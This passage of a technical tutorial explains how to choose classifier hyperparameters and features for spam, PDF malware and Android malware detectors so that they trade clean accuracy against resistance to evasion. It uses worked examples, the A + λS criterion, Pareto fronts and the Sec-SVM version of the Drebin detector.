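Q beats R by 0.90 to 0.87 if only budget 1 counts, but loses by 0.54 to 0.75 if only budget 5 counts. Using a single budget makes sense when the designer has good reason to expect attackers to make about that many changes. Otherwise, it can favour a candidate that does well at that budget but much worse with one more change.

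Demontis and colleagues average over every budget from 1 to M:

S = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_M) / M

Here A_m is the performance on validation data in which the attacker has changed at most m features of each malicious sample. The formula omits the clean result because A already includes it. The average is higher for a detector whose performance declines slowly. With M = 5, R ranks first, Q second and P far behind.

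The choice of M can reverse this ranking. With M = 2, Q still leads R by 0.870 to 0.860, but with M = 3, R leads by 0.850 to 0.833, because R's advantage at the third change outweighs Q's small advantage at the first.

A very large M causes a different problem. Once every candidate's detection rate has reached zero, further budgets add only zeros to the sum, so doubling M from there halves every candidate's S. The ranking by S stays the same, but S counts for half as much in A + λS unless the designer also doubles λ.

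M should therefore reflect how many changes an attacker can make while keeping the malware working. Zhang and colleagues tested spam filters with up to 20 changed words and PDF detectors with up to 50 added keywords. These limits may not suit other applications, where changes may be easier or harder to make.

A plain average treats all budgets as equally likely. A designer who expects small changes to be more common can give each budget a probability p_m and use the weighted average:

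S = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + p_M·A_M

Suppose the designer gives budget 1 a probability of 80% and each of the other four 5%. Q then scores 0.860 and R scores 0.858. If the other four budgets remain equally likely, Q scores higher only when budget 1 has a probability above about 78%. A designer who chooses Q should therefore be able to justify a strong belief that attackers are weak.

A detection rate also counts a barely detected sample the same as an easily detected one. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between them by averaging e^(−ℓ) over altered samples and budgets, where ℓ is the classifier's loss on each sample. With the SVM's loss, which is max(0, 1 − f(x)) for a malicious sample, a sample with a score of f(x) = 0.5 contributes 0.61 and one with f(x) = −1 contributes 0.14.

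This gives partial credit for near misses, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by ten changes the losses without changing any decisions. Regularisation affects this scale, so part of the difference between two candidates may come from scale alone.

### The worst result over several attacks

Demontis and colleagues note that a designer can also measure security over distinct attack settings. Suppose spammers can either insert harmless words or send their text as an image, and that one filter catches 95% of the spam with inserted words and 40% of the image spam, while another catches 65% of each. The first filter has the higher average, 67.5% to 65%, but the second has the higher minimum, 65% to 40%.

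Using the minimum result across attacks makes sense when an attacker can find out which method works and then use it every time, while an average is better when attackers use different methods in proportions the designer can estimate. The minimum also depends on a single result, so one unrealistic attack can decide the choice of hyperparameters.

Simulating more attacks doesn't always add information. A spammer who can insert and disguise words can do everything a spammer limited to insertions can. If the simulation finds the best attack for both, the classifier will never score higher against the more capable spammer than against the weaker one, so the designer can skip simulating the weaker one.

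An attacker may also choose a different method for each sample. Suppose one attack gets 20 of 100 malicious files past a detector, and another gets a different 20 past it. The minimum detection rate across the two attacks is 80%. But an attacker who can try both on every file gets 40 through, which lowers the detection rate to 60%. To simulate this attacker, the designer should count a file as detected only if the classifier catches every altered version of it.

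### Hardness of evasion

The two-start search of Zhang and colleagues looks for the closest version x* of each malicious sample x that gets past the classifier. Hardness of evasion is the average distance between them:

S = average of c(x*, x) over the malicious samples

For features that are either 0 or 1, the distance c is the number of features changed. If three spam emails need 2, 5 and 8 word changes to evade the classifier, the hardness of evasion is 5.

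If the threshold stays fixed and the attack always finds the best solution, hardness of evasion equals the clean detection rate plus the detection rates at all budgets from 1 upwards. For example, a sample that needs three changes to evade detection is still detected after zero, one and two changes, so it counts in three detection rates. Hardness of evasion also includes detection at budgets above M, which an average over budgets 1 to M leaves out.

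Later budgets can change which classifier scores higher. Suppose R's detection rate falls to 0 at the sixth change, while Q still detects 50% of samples at the sixth and none at the seventh. From budget 1 onwards, Q's detection rates add up to 4.20 and R's to 4.10. If the two have equal clean detection rates, Q has the greater hardness of evasion, although R does better at four of the first five budgets.

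A few very difficult samples can also dominate the average. If nine of ten files need one change and the last needs 91, hardness of evasion is 10. If all ten need eight changes, it is 8, even though a single change gets 90% of the files through in the first case and none in the second. Some samples may be unable to evade the classifier, like the email that cannot get past five-word filter Q through insertions alone. The designer then needs a cap, such as counting every sample still detected after 20 changes as needing 21.

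The threshold also affects the result. If the designer raises the constant b of five-word filter P by 1.2, the spammer needs three changes instead of two. This increases the filter's apparent security without improving its weights, and the filter will flag more legitimate email. To avoid rewarding this, the designer should set every candidate's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before counting changes.

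In Zhang and colleagues' spam experiment, attackers needed more changes to evade the classifier when its features were chosen with this measure. This held for every feature-set size, and accuracy on unattacked data did not fall significantly. The same feature sets also did better at fixed attack budgets, so the two kinds of score agreed in this experiment.

### Putting S on the same scale as A

A detection rate lies between 0 and 1, but a count of changes can be 5 or 50. Suppose one candidate has a clean detection rate (A) of 0.97 and takes 6 changes (S) to evade, while another has a rate of 0.90 and takes 12. With λ = 0.5, A + λS is 3.97 for the first and 6.90 for the second. The difference in S adds 3 to the second total, and a difference in A could never add more than 1.

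The units of S also vary between applications. Zhang and colleagues divided keyword counts in PDF files by 100, so an S of 0.2 meant 20 added keywords, while an S of 5 in the spam experiment meant five changed words. To handle this, they divided λ by the largest S among the candidates at each stage of feature selection. For the two candidates above, the largest S is 12, and the totals become 0.97 + 0.5 × 6/12 = 1.22 and 0.90 + 0.5 × 12/12 = 1.40.

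This makes each candidate's total depend on which others are being compared. Suppose the designer adds a third candidate that takes 60 changes to evade but detects only 40% of clean malware. The original two now score 0.97 + 0.5 × 6/60 = 1.02 and 0.90 + 0.5 × 12/60 = 1.00. Adding the third candidate has reversed their order, even though it scores only 0.40 + 0.5 × 60/60 = 0.90 itself.

Dividing by a fixed number avoids this. If the designer caps the count at 20 changes and divides by 20, S lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other candidates. An average of detection rates needs no rescaling if A is also a detection rate, but λ still determines how much clean performance the designer will give up to move from P to Q or R.

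### Weight evenness

Weight evenness, which Zhang and colleagues tried as a substitute for simulated attacks, has an exact definition. Let F_k be the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest of the d weights. Then:

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d)]

Five-word filter P has absolute weights of 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6, in descending order. Their cumulative shares of the total are 0.32, 0.56, 0.74, 0.90 and 1, which add up to 3.53. The filter's evenness is therefore ½ × (5 − 3.53) = 0.73.

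Demontis and colleagues give a mathematical argument for spreading weight evenly across features. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, changing K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The average fall per change therefore cannot exceed the largest absolute weight. If the absolute weights sum to 1, the largest is as small as possible when they all equal 1/d, where d is the number of features. This is why their secure version of the SVM limits the size of each weight.

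The argument limits how fast a score can fall, but the number of changes needed also depends on the starting score. If each change lowers the score by at most 0.1 and a spam email scores 0.15, two changes may be enough. If each change lowers it by at most 0.5 and the email scores 2.75, the spammer needs at least six. This may partly explain why weight evenness failed the test on 200 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used the Pearson correlation in that test, which is 1 or −1 if two quantities lie on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

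Evenly spread weights are also not the best defence against every attack. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) apply a result from robust optimisation, the study of decisions under worst-case data errors. Under mild conditions, training an SVM against the worst bounded changes to its training samples is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The best penalty depends on the limits on the attacker's changes.

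The table compares two classifiers with four features. One has four weights of 0.5, and the other has a single weight of 1 and three of 0.

| Attacker's limit | Largest fall in the score | Even weights | Single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes add up to 1 | Largest absolute weight | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared changes add up to 1 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Each feature changes by at most 1 | Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 1 |

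Evenly distributed weights help against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, as spammers and malware writers usually do. They make no difference here if the attacker's limit is on the squared changes, and they reduce security if the attacker can change every feature by the full amount.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues also used evenness instead of simulated attacks to choose hyperparameters. Their measure, E, is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. They used 5-fold cross-validation to maximise AUC + αE + βZ, where Z is the share of weights equal to zero. A classifier with more zero weights needs less computation to run. They set α to 0.2 for spam and 0.1 for PDF malware, and β to 0.1 for both. They attacked the classifiers only after training, using 250 malicious test samples, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

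An SVM that penalises the largest weight was the most secure in both applications, as the theory predicts. One that penalises a mixture of the largest weight and the sum of all weights had less even weights than an ordinary SVM, but withstood the PDF attack better. Demontis, Russu and colleagues explain that the attacker could only add keywords, whereas the evenness measure E treats all changes alike. Penalising large weights during training can therefore improve security, even though evenness is a poor way to rank trained classifiers.

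A substitute can take into account whether an attacker can raise or lower feature values. In their PDF experiment, Zhang and colleagues noticed that their method mainly chose features with higher values in malicious files than in benign ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those values to imitate a benign file. The researchers suggest scoring features by this property, which requires neither training nor attacking a classifier, but they leave the idea for future work.

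### Evenness of explanations

Weight evenness gives every sample the same score, although some samples are easier for an attacker to disguise than others. Melis and colleagues measure how evenly the classifier relies on the features of each sample. In one version, they calculate each feature's contribution by multiplying its gradient by its value. For a linear classifier with features of 0 or 1, the contribution is the feature's weight if the feature is present and zero otherwise. They then compute evenness from the 1,000 largest contributions and average it over samples. This measure takes the data into account, and Zhang and colleagues had suspected that the weakness of weight evenness was that it did not.

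Melis and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier against an attacker who could only add features, using two collections of Android applications, one from 2010–2012 and one from 2014–2016. For each classifier, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the evenness of individual malware samples and their robustness measure based on e^(−ℓ). On the older collection, the correlations ranged from 0.47 for ridge regression to 0.80 for an SVM with an RBF kernel. On the newer one, the correlation was 0.61 for the secure SVM but only 0.18 for ridge regression.

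The plain gradient, not multiplied by the feature values, did badly. For a linear classifier it is the same for every sample, so it cannot distinguish them. For the SVM with an RBF kernel on the newer collection, the correlation was −0.78, so samples with more even gradients tended to be less robust.

These correlations are across samples within one classifier, but a designer choosing hyperparameters has to compare classifiers. Melis and colleagues also found a relationship between average evenness and the mean detection rate over budgets 1 to 50, but they compared five learning algorithms with hyperparameters already chosen on clean data, rather than many settings of the same algorithm. Their results make evenness of explanations more promising than weight evenness, but do not show that a designer can use it to choose between two values of C.

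The version above needs one gradient per sample, while a simulated attack on a non-linear classifier may need thousands. This saving in computation matters less for linear classifiers, because the greedy attack is already fast.

When several settings gave clean detection rates within one percentage point of each other, Melis and colleagues chose the most strongly regularised classifier, expecting it to be more robust. This rule takes almost no extra computation, but it cannot help where regularisation makes little difference, as in the PDF experiment, where the attack defeated the linear SVM at every value of C.

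### Unequal weights for the two errors

A designer can also favour security by penalising missed detections more heavily on ordinary validation data. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) did this in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* for a system that detects resizing, filtering and other processing in photographs. The system combines an ordinary two-class SVM with one-class SVMs, which each learn the region occupied by examples of a single class and reject everything outside it.

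For the one-class SVMs, Barni and colleagues chose the hyperparameters that minimised

α · P_fa + β · P_md

P_fa is the share of untouched images that the classifier flags, and P_md is the share of manipulated images that it misses. The weights α and β were 0.2 and 0.8 for two of the one-class SVMs, 0.1 and 0.9 for the one that makes the final decision, and equal for the two-class SVM.

Suppose one setting flags 2% of untouched images and misses 8% of manipulated ones, while another flags 10% and misses 2%. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the first setting has the lower weighted error, 0.05 against 0.06. If false alarms are weighted 0.2 and misses 0.8, the second has the lower error, 0.036 against 0.068. Barni and colleagues reason that a setting like the second accepts a smaller region as untouched, so an attacker has to distort a manipulated image more to move it into that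 region.

The validation set contains no attacked images, so P_md doesn't measure how much distortion an attacker needs. Two settings can miss the same share of ordinary manipulated images while the ones they detect lie at very different distances from the boundary. Unequal weights therefore express a preference for caution rather than an estimate of S.

Barni and colleagues acknowledge that one-class classifiers can also perform worse when there is no attack. On resized images compressed as JPEG files at quality 85, the one-class SVM trained on untouched images was right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the two-class SVM. The complete system, which combines the classifiers, recovered most of the loss and reached 88%.

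### Screening candidates before the attack

A substitute that is too unreliable to identify the best candidate may still save time by eliminating weak ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis mainly about computer vision, proposes the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for this purpose. It predicts when a model will fail under attack so that designers can reject vulnerable architectures early. Meyers also reports that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries, so a designer should test any screening measure before relying on it.

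One way to check the substitute is to simulate attacks on a small, varied group of candidates and compare their ranking by S with their ranking by the substitute. If the substitute ranks one of the most secure candidates near the bottom, screening with it could remove the best setting before the attack simulation begins.

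## Weighing accuracy against security

A designer who has computed A and S for every candidate often finds that no candidate is best on both. Cárdenas, Taban and Baras (2006), in *A Unified Framework of Information Assurance*, point out that most security algorithms cannot achieve perfect security without severe operating costs, such as false alarms, so perfect security is not an economically rational goal. The designer has to settle on a compromise. Under the rule that Demontis and colleagues use, this means choosing the setting with the largest value of

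A + λS

The malware detectors P, Q and R illustrate the choice. Their security scores are the averages over budgets 1 to 5 from the previous section. Their clean detection rates are also invented, and are again given at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Clean detection rate (A) | Security score (S) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Q | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| R | 0.88 | 0.82 |

### What λ means

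λ is the amount of clean accuracy that the designer will give up for each unit of S. With λ = 0.5, a gain of 0.10 in S makes up for a loss of 0.05 in A.

One way to choose λ is to estimate how much of the malware attackers will manipulate. Suppose they manipulate a share π of the malicious samples and leave the rest unchanged. In the model of attacked data by Biggio and colleagues, π is the probability p(T = 1 | malicious). The detector catches a share A of the unchanged samples and a share S of the manipulated ones, so its expected detection rate is

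(1 − π)A + πS

Dividing by 1 − π doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, and gives

A + [π/(1 − π)]·S

A designer who sets λ = π/(1 − π) therefore chooses the candidate with the highest expected detection rate. In the other direction, π = λ/(1 + λ):

| λ | Share of malicious samples manipulated (π) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

This interpretation depends on several conditions:

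- A and S use the same measure, such as the detection rate. If S is hardness of evasion, which counts changes, λ has no such meaning.
- The detector has the same threshold for clean and manipulated samples.
- Attackers use each budget as often as S assumes.
- The simulated attacks are about as effective as the real ones. If the designer simulates perfect knowledge and real attackers know less, S is too low, and the formula exaggerates the harm they do.
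- Missing a manipulated sample does as much harm as missing an unchanged one.

The designer can drop the last condition by adding a factor to the formula. If a missed manipulated sample does r times as much harm as a missed unchanged one, then λ = rπ/(1 − π). The factor r may be greater than 1 if, for example, attackers who disguise their malware are after more valuable targets. If they manipulate 1% of samples and each miss does ten times the harm, λ is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

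Demontis and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for their Android detector, which corresponds to a π of about 1%. Their S lies between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible rise would offset a loss of only one percentage point in clean detection. Moving from P to Q raises S by 0.35, which adds 0.0035 to the total, but the loss in A subtracts 0.02, so a designer using this λ would keep P. With such a small λ, security mainly matters when choosing between candidates whose clean detection rates are almost equal.

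λ has a different role from C, the weight inside the SVM's training objective. Changing C changes the classifier that training produces. Changing λ only changes the ranking of classifiers that the designer has already trained and attacked, so trying another value takes almost no computation. Some training methods include altered samples in the training loss and give them a weight of their own. That weight is a hyperparameter like C, and the designer can choose it by comparing A + λS. But maximising A + λS cannot settle λ itself, because S is never negative and a larger λ can only raise the total.

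### Choosing among P, Q and R

P and Q have equal totals when the clean detection lost by moving to Q equals λ times the security gained:

0.96 − 0.94 = λ × (0.74 − 0.39)

This gives λ ≈ 0.057. The same calculation for Q and R gives λ = 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. P is therefore the best choice when λ is below about 0.057, Q when it is between about 0.057 and 0.75, and R when it is above 0.75.

| λ | P | Q | R | Choice |
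|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.888 | P |
| 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.921 | P |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.014 | 0.962 | Q |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.310 | 1.290 | Q |
| 1 | 1.350 | 1.680 | 1.700 | R |

P is the best choice if π, the share of malware that attackers manipulate, is below about 5%, Q if it is between about 5% and 43%, and R if it is higher. The designer doesn't need an exact figure, because knowing that π is probably between 10% and 40% is enough to choose Q.

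The boundaries are uncertain because A and S are estimates. P would win up to λ ≈ 0.086 if Q's true clean detection rate were 0.93, but only up to 0.029 if it were 0.95. In a fold with 200 malicious samples, one percentage point is two samples. Calculating the boundaries separately for each fold would show how far they move. If the preferred λ is close to a boundary and the winner changes from fold to fold, the data are not enough to settle the choice.

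### A good candidate that never wins

Suppose the designer also trains a detector T, with a clean detection rate of 0.95 and a security score of 0.50. T catches more unaltered malware than Q or R and withstands attack better than P, so no other candidate beats it on both measures. Yet T doesn't have the largest total for any λ, because it beats P only if λ is above 0.091 and beats Q only if λ is below 0.042.

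A graph of S against A shows why. The midpoint of the straight line from P to Q has an A of 0.95 and an S of 0.565. T has the same A but a lower S, so it lies below the line. For any positive λ, P or Q has a total at least as large as that of every point on the line between them, and so a larger total than any point below the line, including T.

The designer may still have a good reason to choose T. Suppose the company that will use the detector accepts a loss of at most one percentage point of clean detection from the best candidate. P and T meet this limit, and T is the more secure of the two. Q would lose two points, so the designer can't choose it, however secure it is.

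Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the choice between detectors as a problem with several criteria and describe two general ways to solve it, which they consider complementary. The designer can combine the criteria into one function, as in A + λS, or compare them directly on a trade-off curve. In their example, a company chooses between two systems, one of which detects a tenth more attacks but raises a hundred times as many false alarms.

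To compare A and S directly, the designer can discard every candidate that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The remaining candidates form the undominated set, or Pareto front, which includes P, Q, R and T. The designer would discard a detector with A = 0.93 and S = 0.60 because Q is better on both measures.

| Method | What the designer decides | Result for P, Q, R and T |
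|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ | P, then Q above 0.057 and R above 0.75 |
| Limit on clean loss | Largest acceptable loss | P, then T from 1 point, Q from 2 and R from 8 |
| Undominated set | Nothing until the results are in | All four remain |
| Worst-case choice | Which attacks are possible | R if attackers may manipulate every sample |

A limit on clean loss is easy to explain to the detector's users, and it makes sense when they cannot accept a larger loss. But it ignores differences between losses within the limit. If another detector had A = 0.96 and S = 0.499, the designer would still have to choose T, giving up 0.01 in A to gain 0.001 in S. A weighted sum avoids such poor trades. The limit also creates a sharp cut-off. If Q's estimated clean detection rate rose from 0.949 to 0.951, Q would replace T, although a difference of 0.002 may be due to chance.

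Looking at the undominated set first lets the designer see how much clean detection is lost for each gain in security. Going from P to T lowers clean detection by one point and raises S by 0.11, while going from T to Q lowers it by another point and raises S by 0.24. The designer might then reconsider the one-point limit. But the set doesn't identify a single best candidate, and a large grid of hyperparameters may leave dozens of settings in it. Some may be there only because their estimates were too favorable by chance.

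### Preparing for the worst case

In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) argue that a classifier facing an adversary needs to perform well under the worst attack considered feasible, not only on average. In one of their examples, intruders cannot disguise their attacks but can choose how often to attack. The detector raises an alarm for 75% of intrusions and for 50% of normal events. An operator decides whether to investigate, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

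If the operator follows every alarm and there are no intrusions, half the decisions are wrong. If the operator ignores one alarm in five at random, the error rate on normal events falls to 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The operator investigates 0.8 × 75% = 60% of intrusions, so the error rate on intrusions is also 40%. The overall error rate is therefore 40% however often the intruders attack. Cárdenas and Baras show that no strategy guarantees a lower error rate.

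Attackers can choose the share π of malware that they manipulate. Each malware detector has a lower S than A, so the worst case is always the largest π that the designer considers possible. If attackers might manipulate all the malware, A no longer matters and the designer should choose R, which has the highest S. If they can manipulate at most 20% of it, the worst-case detection rates are 84.6% for P, 86.0% for T, 86.8% for R and 90.0% for Q, so the designer should choose Q. The weighted sum with λ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 gives the same choice. The designer no longer has to estimate the actual share, but still needs an upper limit for it.

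Cárdenas and colleagues model evasion with a number β, the largest share of attacks that an intruder can make undetectable. A detector that normally catches a share P_D of intrusions then catches only P_D(1 − β). If β were the same for every detector, evasion would not change their ranking by detection rate. The researchers therefore let β differ between detectors, but acknowledge that its values are hard to estimate.

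Simulated attacks provide an estimate. Setting A(1 − β) equal to (1 − π)A + πS gives

β = π(1 − S/A)

If attackers manipulate 20% of the malware, β is about 0.12 for P, 0.04 for Q and 0.01 for R. A designer who also cares about the worst case within each attack should take S from the strongest budget instead of an average. At budget 5, P detects only 5% of the altered samples, and its β rises to 0.19.

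### Choosing features with G + λS

Zhang and colleagues combined a weighted sum with a limit on clean loss. They selected features by maximising G + λS, where G was ordinary classification accuracy and S was hardness of evasion, and used the limit to choose λ. They compared the results with ordinary feature selection, which maximises G alone, in two applications:

| | Spam filtering | PDF malware detection |
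|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with an RBF kernel |
| Available features | 500 words | 114 keywords |
| Method of selection | Start with none and add one at a time | Start with all and remove one at a time |
| Training and test samples per run | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Largest attack in the final test | 20 changed words | 50 added keywords |

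The emails came from the TREC 2007 corpus. Zhang and colleagues took the vocabulary from the first 5,000 emails and drew the samples for each run at random from the rest, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails. The PDF collection contained 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files. The researchers took the keywords from the first 1,000 files and counted how often each occurred in a file, capping the count at 100.

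Before the spam experiment, λ was selected from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by 5-fold cross-validation on the training data. The detection rate was measured at 1% false positives, both without an attack and with up to 20 changed words. The selected value was 0.5, the highest that lowered detection without an attack by at most one percentage point. The PDF malware experiment followed the same setup and used 0.9, the largest of the three values, so an even larger λ might have worked better there.

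They also explain why a larger λ doesn't always improve detection under attack. If λ is too large, the selected features may be poor at telling malicious samples from benign ones. The detection rate is then low both with and without an attack.

These values of λ don't mean that attackers manipulate 33% or 47% of the samples, because S was a number of changes while G was an accuracy. They also rescale λ by the largest S at each stage, which changes its effect. Suppose adding one word would give a filter that takes 10 changes to evade, the largest S at that stage, and adding a different word instead would give one that takes 9.8. With λ = 0.5, the security terms differ by 0.5 × 0.2/10 = 0.01, which offsets one percentage point of accuracy. Since candidates at the same stage differ by only one feature, their scores are probably often this close. A λ of 0.5 can therefore have a modest effect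 here, although it would have a large one in the comparison of P, Q and R.

Without an attack, the two methods detected similar amounts of spam. The ordinary method was occasionally better, but the difference was not significant at the 95% level in a Student's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs. With only five runs, the test could easily miss a small loss. Under attack, the features selected with G + λS did significantly better at every budget and at all four reported feature set sizes, from 100 to 400 words. But even an attacker with limited knowledge, using a substitute filter trained on only 500 emails, might still evade the real filter almost every time by changing 20 words.

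The PDF results varied more from run to run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller training sets and the non-linear classifier were responsible. Performance without an attack did not fall significantly. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, only a few of the gains were statistically significant. Against an attacker with limited knowledge, the gains were significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three keywords.

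Zhang and colleagues took attacks into account only when choosing features. They chose the SVM's C, and the kernel width γ in the PDF experiment, by an inner round of 5-fold cross-validation that maximised clean accuracy. They tried 21 values of C, combined with 7 values of γ for PDF files, and usually chose C = 1 for spam and C = 256 and γ = 0.5 for PDF malware. The experiments show that a weighted sum can improve the choice of features, but they don't test it on C or γ. That test would require simulating attacks in the inner round too, for up to 147 combinations of C and γ at every step of the feature search.

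Using a limit on clean loss to choose λ can also give a different result from applying it directly to the candidates. With P, Q, R and T, the same three values of λ would select Q at 0.1 and 0.5 and R at 0.9, and the designer would have to reject both because each loses more than one point. Smaller values would lead back to P, with no gain in security. T would meet the limit, but the designer would never see it because no λ gives it the largest total. The designer should therefore keep the A and S of every candidate, not just the winner for each λ.

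### Whether λ is arbitrary

Adjusting λ can make P, Q or R the winner, so a sceptic may say that the formula only disguises a personal preference. Researchers faced the same objection in the early 2000s, when they began comparing intrusion detectors by the cost of their errors.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated the expected cost of running a detector from its error rates, the probability p that a session is an intrusion, and the ratio C of the cost of a missed intrusion to the cost of a false alarm. (This C has nothing to do with the SVM's.) If D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and the operator follows the detector's advice, the expected cost per session is

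C · p · (1 − D) + (1 − p) · F

measured in units of one false alarm. Minimising this cost is the same as maximising [C · p/(1 − p)] · D − F. The factor in square brackets has the same form as λ = rπ/(1 − π), since each multiplies a ratio of harms by the odds of an attack. The difference is in what the designer is trading. Ulvila and Gaffney weigh detection against false alarms, while λ weighs detection of manipulated samples against detection of unchanged ones.

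They also reported ranges like those for P, Q and R. One detector could run at several settings. The first setting caught 60% of intrusions and raised 2 false alarms per 100,000 normal sessions, and the next caught 66% and raised 5. With C = 500, the second setting is better than the first when 500 × 0.06 × p exceeds 0.00003, that is, when more than about one session in a million is an intrusion. Above two in a million, another setting was better.

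To see which range applied, they used data from a 1998 test of intrusion detectors sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The data included 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, or about 65 per million. At that rate, the best setting caught 72% of intrusions and raised 15 false alarms per 100,000 normal sessions. It would be best to ignore the alarms if fewer than about one in 15 million sessions were intrusions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.7% were.

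The cost ratio of 500 was an assumption, and critics objected that such costs are subjective. To avoid using costs, Gu and colleagues proposed the intrusion detection capability in 2006. It measures how much the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an intrusion is taking place, as a share of the original uncertainty. This measure looks more objective because nobody has to choose the costs.

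Cárdenas and colleagues showed that maximising this measure is equivalent to minimising an expected cost with particular built-in costs. For one detector from the DARPA test, the implied costs were 0.22 for a false alarm, 2.8 for a detected intrusion and 15.5 for a missed one. Missing an intrusion rather than detecting it therefore added 12.7, about 59 times the cost of a false alarm. An organisation might disagree with that ratio, which isn't visible in the formula.

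The same applies to A + λS. A designer who uses ordinary cross-validation sets λ to zero, which assumes either that attackers never manipulate anything or that missing their samples does no harm. Preferring P to Q, for whatever reason, implies a λ below 0.057. Stating λ explicitly lets other people judge whether they agree with it.

The designer can also base λ on evidence. According to Ulvila and Gaffney, the cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and slower service for users during the investigation. The cost of a missed intrusion includes the damage done before somebody discovers it and the work of restoring the system. They recommend that an organisation use its own records where possible, because industry surveys can only suggest a range and companies are reluctant to share their figures. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) sets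 out a framework that expresses the costs of resources, labour and attacks in dollars.

Estimating π is harder, because the manipulated samples that evade a detector don't appear in its records. Suppose detector P receives 1,000 malicious samples, of which attackers have manipulated 200. It catches 768 of the 800 unchanged samples and 78 of the manipulated ones. Only 9% of the samples it catches are manipulated, although the true share is 20%. A designer who used the 9% would set λ to about 0.10 instead of 0.25. Dividing each count by the corresponding detection rate corrects this: 78/0.39 = 200 and 768/0.96 = 800. The correction relies on the estimate of S, so it will exaggerate π if real attacks are weaker than the simulated ones.

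The share can also change after the designer chooses a detector. Spammers have little reason to disguise their emails if a weak filter lets most of them through, but they may start when a better filter blocks them. A value of λ based on past data from a weak filter may therefore be too low.

Cárdenas and colleagues suggest adjusting the costs as operators gain experience. If operators get more false alarms than they can investigate, they can raise the cost assigned to a false alarm and move the detector to a setting that produces fewer. If the best setting eventually becomes one that raises no alarms, the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and the organisation has to hire more operators or find a better detector. A designer can revise λ in the same way if the scores of all the candidates are still available.

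The classifier's users sometimes disagree about how harmful different errors are, or cannot put a number on the harm. Cárdenas and Baras say such a trade-off may be a qualitative judgement best left to the user. The designer can then give users A and S for every undominated candidate, and any range of λ in which it wins. T would be listed without a range, but a user who can accept losing only one point of clean detection could still choose it.

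## A complete example: an Android malware detector

In 2017, Demontis and colleagues applied the whole procedure to Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. They limited Drebin's weights, chose the limits using A + λS, and attacked the resulting classifier in several ways. Other researchers have since attacked the same classifier with working applications and compared it with newer detectors, providing independent evidence on how well the 2017 results hold up.

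### Drebin's features and classifier

Drebin examines an app without running it. This takes so little computation that a phone can do it. From the manifest, Drebin takes the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system messages they respond to. From the compiled code, it takes calls to functions that require a permission, the permissions the code actually uses, calls that can reach sensitive data, and network addresses.

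Each item is a text string used as a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. For example, an app that reads the phone's identity number but doesn't ask to send text messages has a 1 for the function call getDeviceId and a 0 for the permission SEND_SMS.

Demontis and colleagues found more than a million different strings in their apps. They kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps, which did not significantly change accuracy. About 7,000 of these came from the code and 3,000 from the manifest.

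Drebin's classifier is a linear SVM, so an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, plus the bias b. As Melis and colleagues describe, Drebin also lists the features that raised or lowered the score most, with their weights. This list helps a user understand the decision, but it would also help an attacker decide what to change first.

### Why limits on the weights help

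The largest weight in the ordinary SVM was about 2.5 on average, so an attacker could lower an app's score by that much with a single change. The secure version, Sec-SVM, minimises the same training objective as the ordinary SVM but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound:

w_lb ≤ wₖ ≤ w_ub for every feature k

At each small training step, the algorithm takes a few apps from the training set, adjusts the weights to reduce the objective on them, and resets any weight outside the permitted range to the nearest bound. The constant b has no bounds.

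If no weight can be larger than u in absolute value, no single change can lower the score by more than u. An app that scores 3 therefore needs at least seven changes if u = 0.5, but might need only two if the largest weight is 2.5.

The bounds would be of little use if they also made all the scores smaller, but the training objective discourages this by penalising malicious apps that score below 1 and benign apps that score above −1. If a malicious and a benign app both avoid the penalty, their scores differ by at least 2, so the apps must differ in at least 2/u features. That is 4 features for u = 0.5 and 20 for u = 0.1. Tight bounds therefore force the classifier to use many features. They can also reduce detection when there is no attack, because some malware may not have enough suspicious features to reach a high score.

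With an upper bound of 0.5, removing a feature lowers the score by at most 0.5. With a lower bound of −0.1, adding one lowers it by at most 0.1. Adding features is safer for the attacker than removing them, so the tighter limit applies to the easier change.

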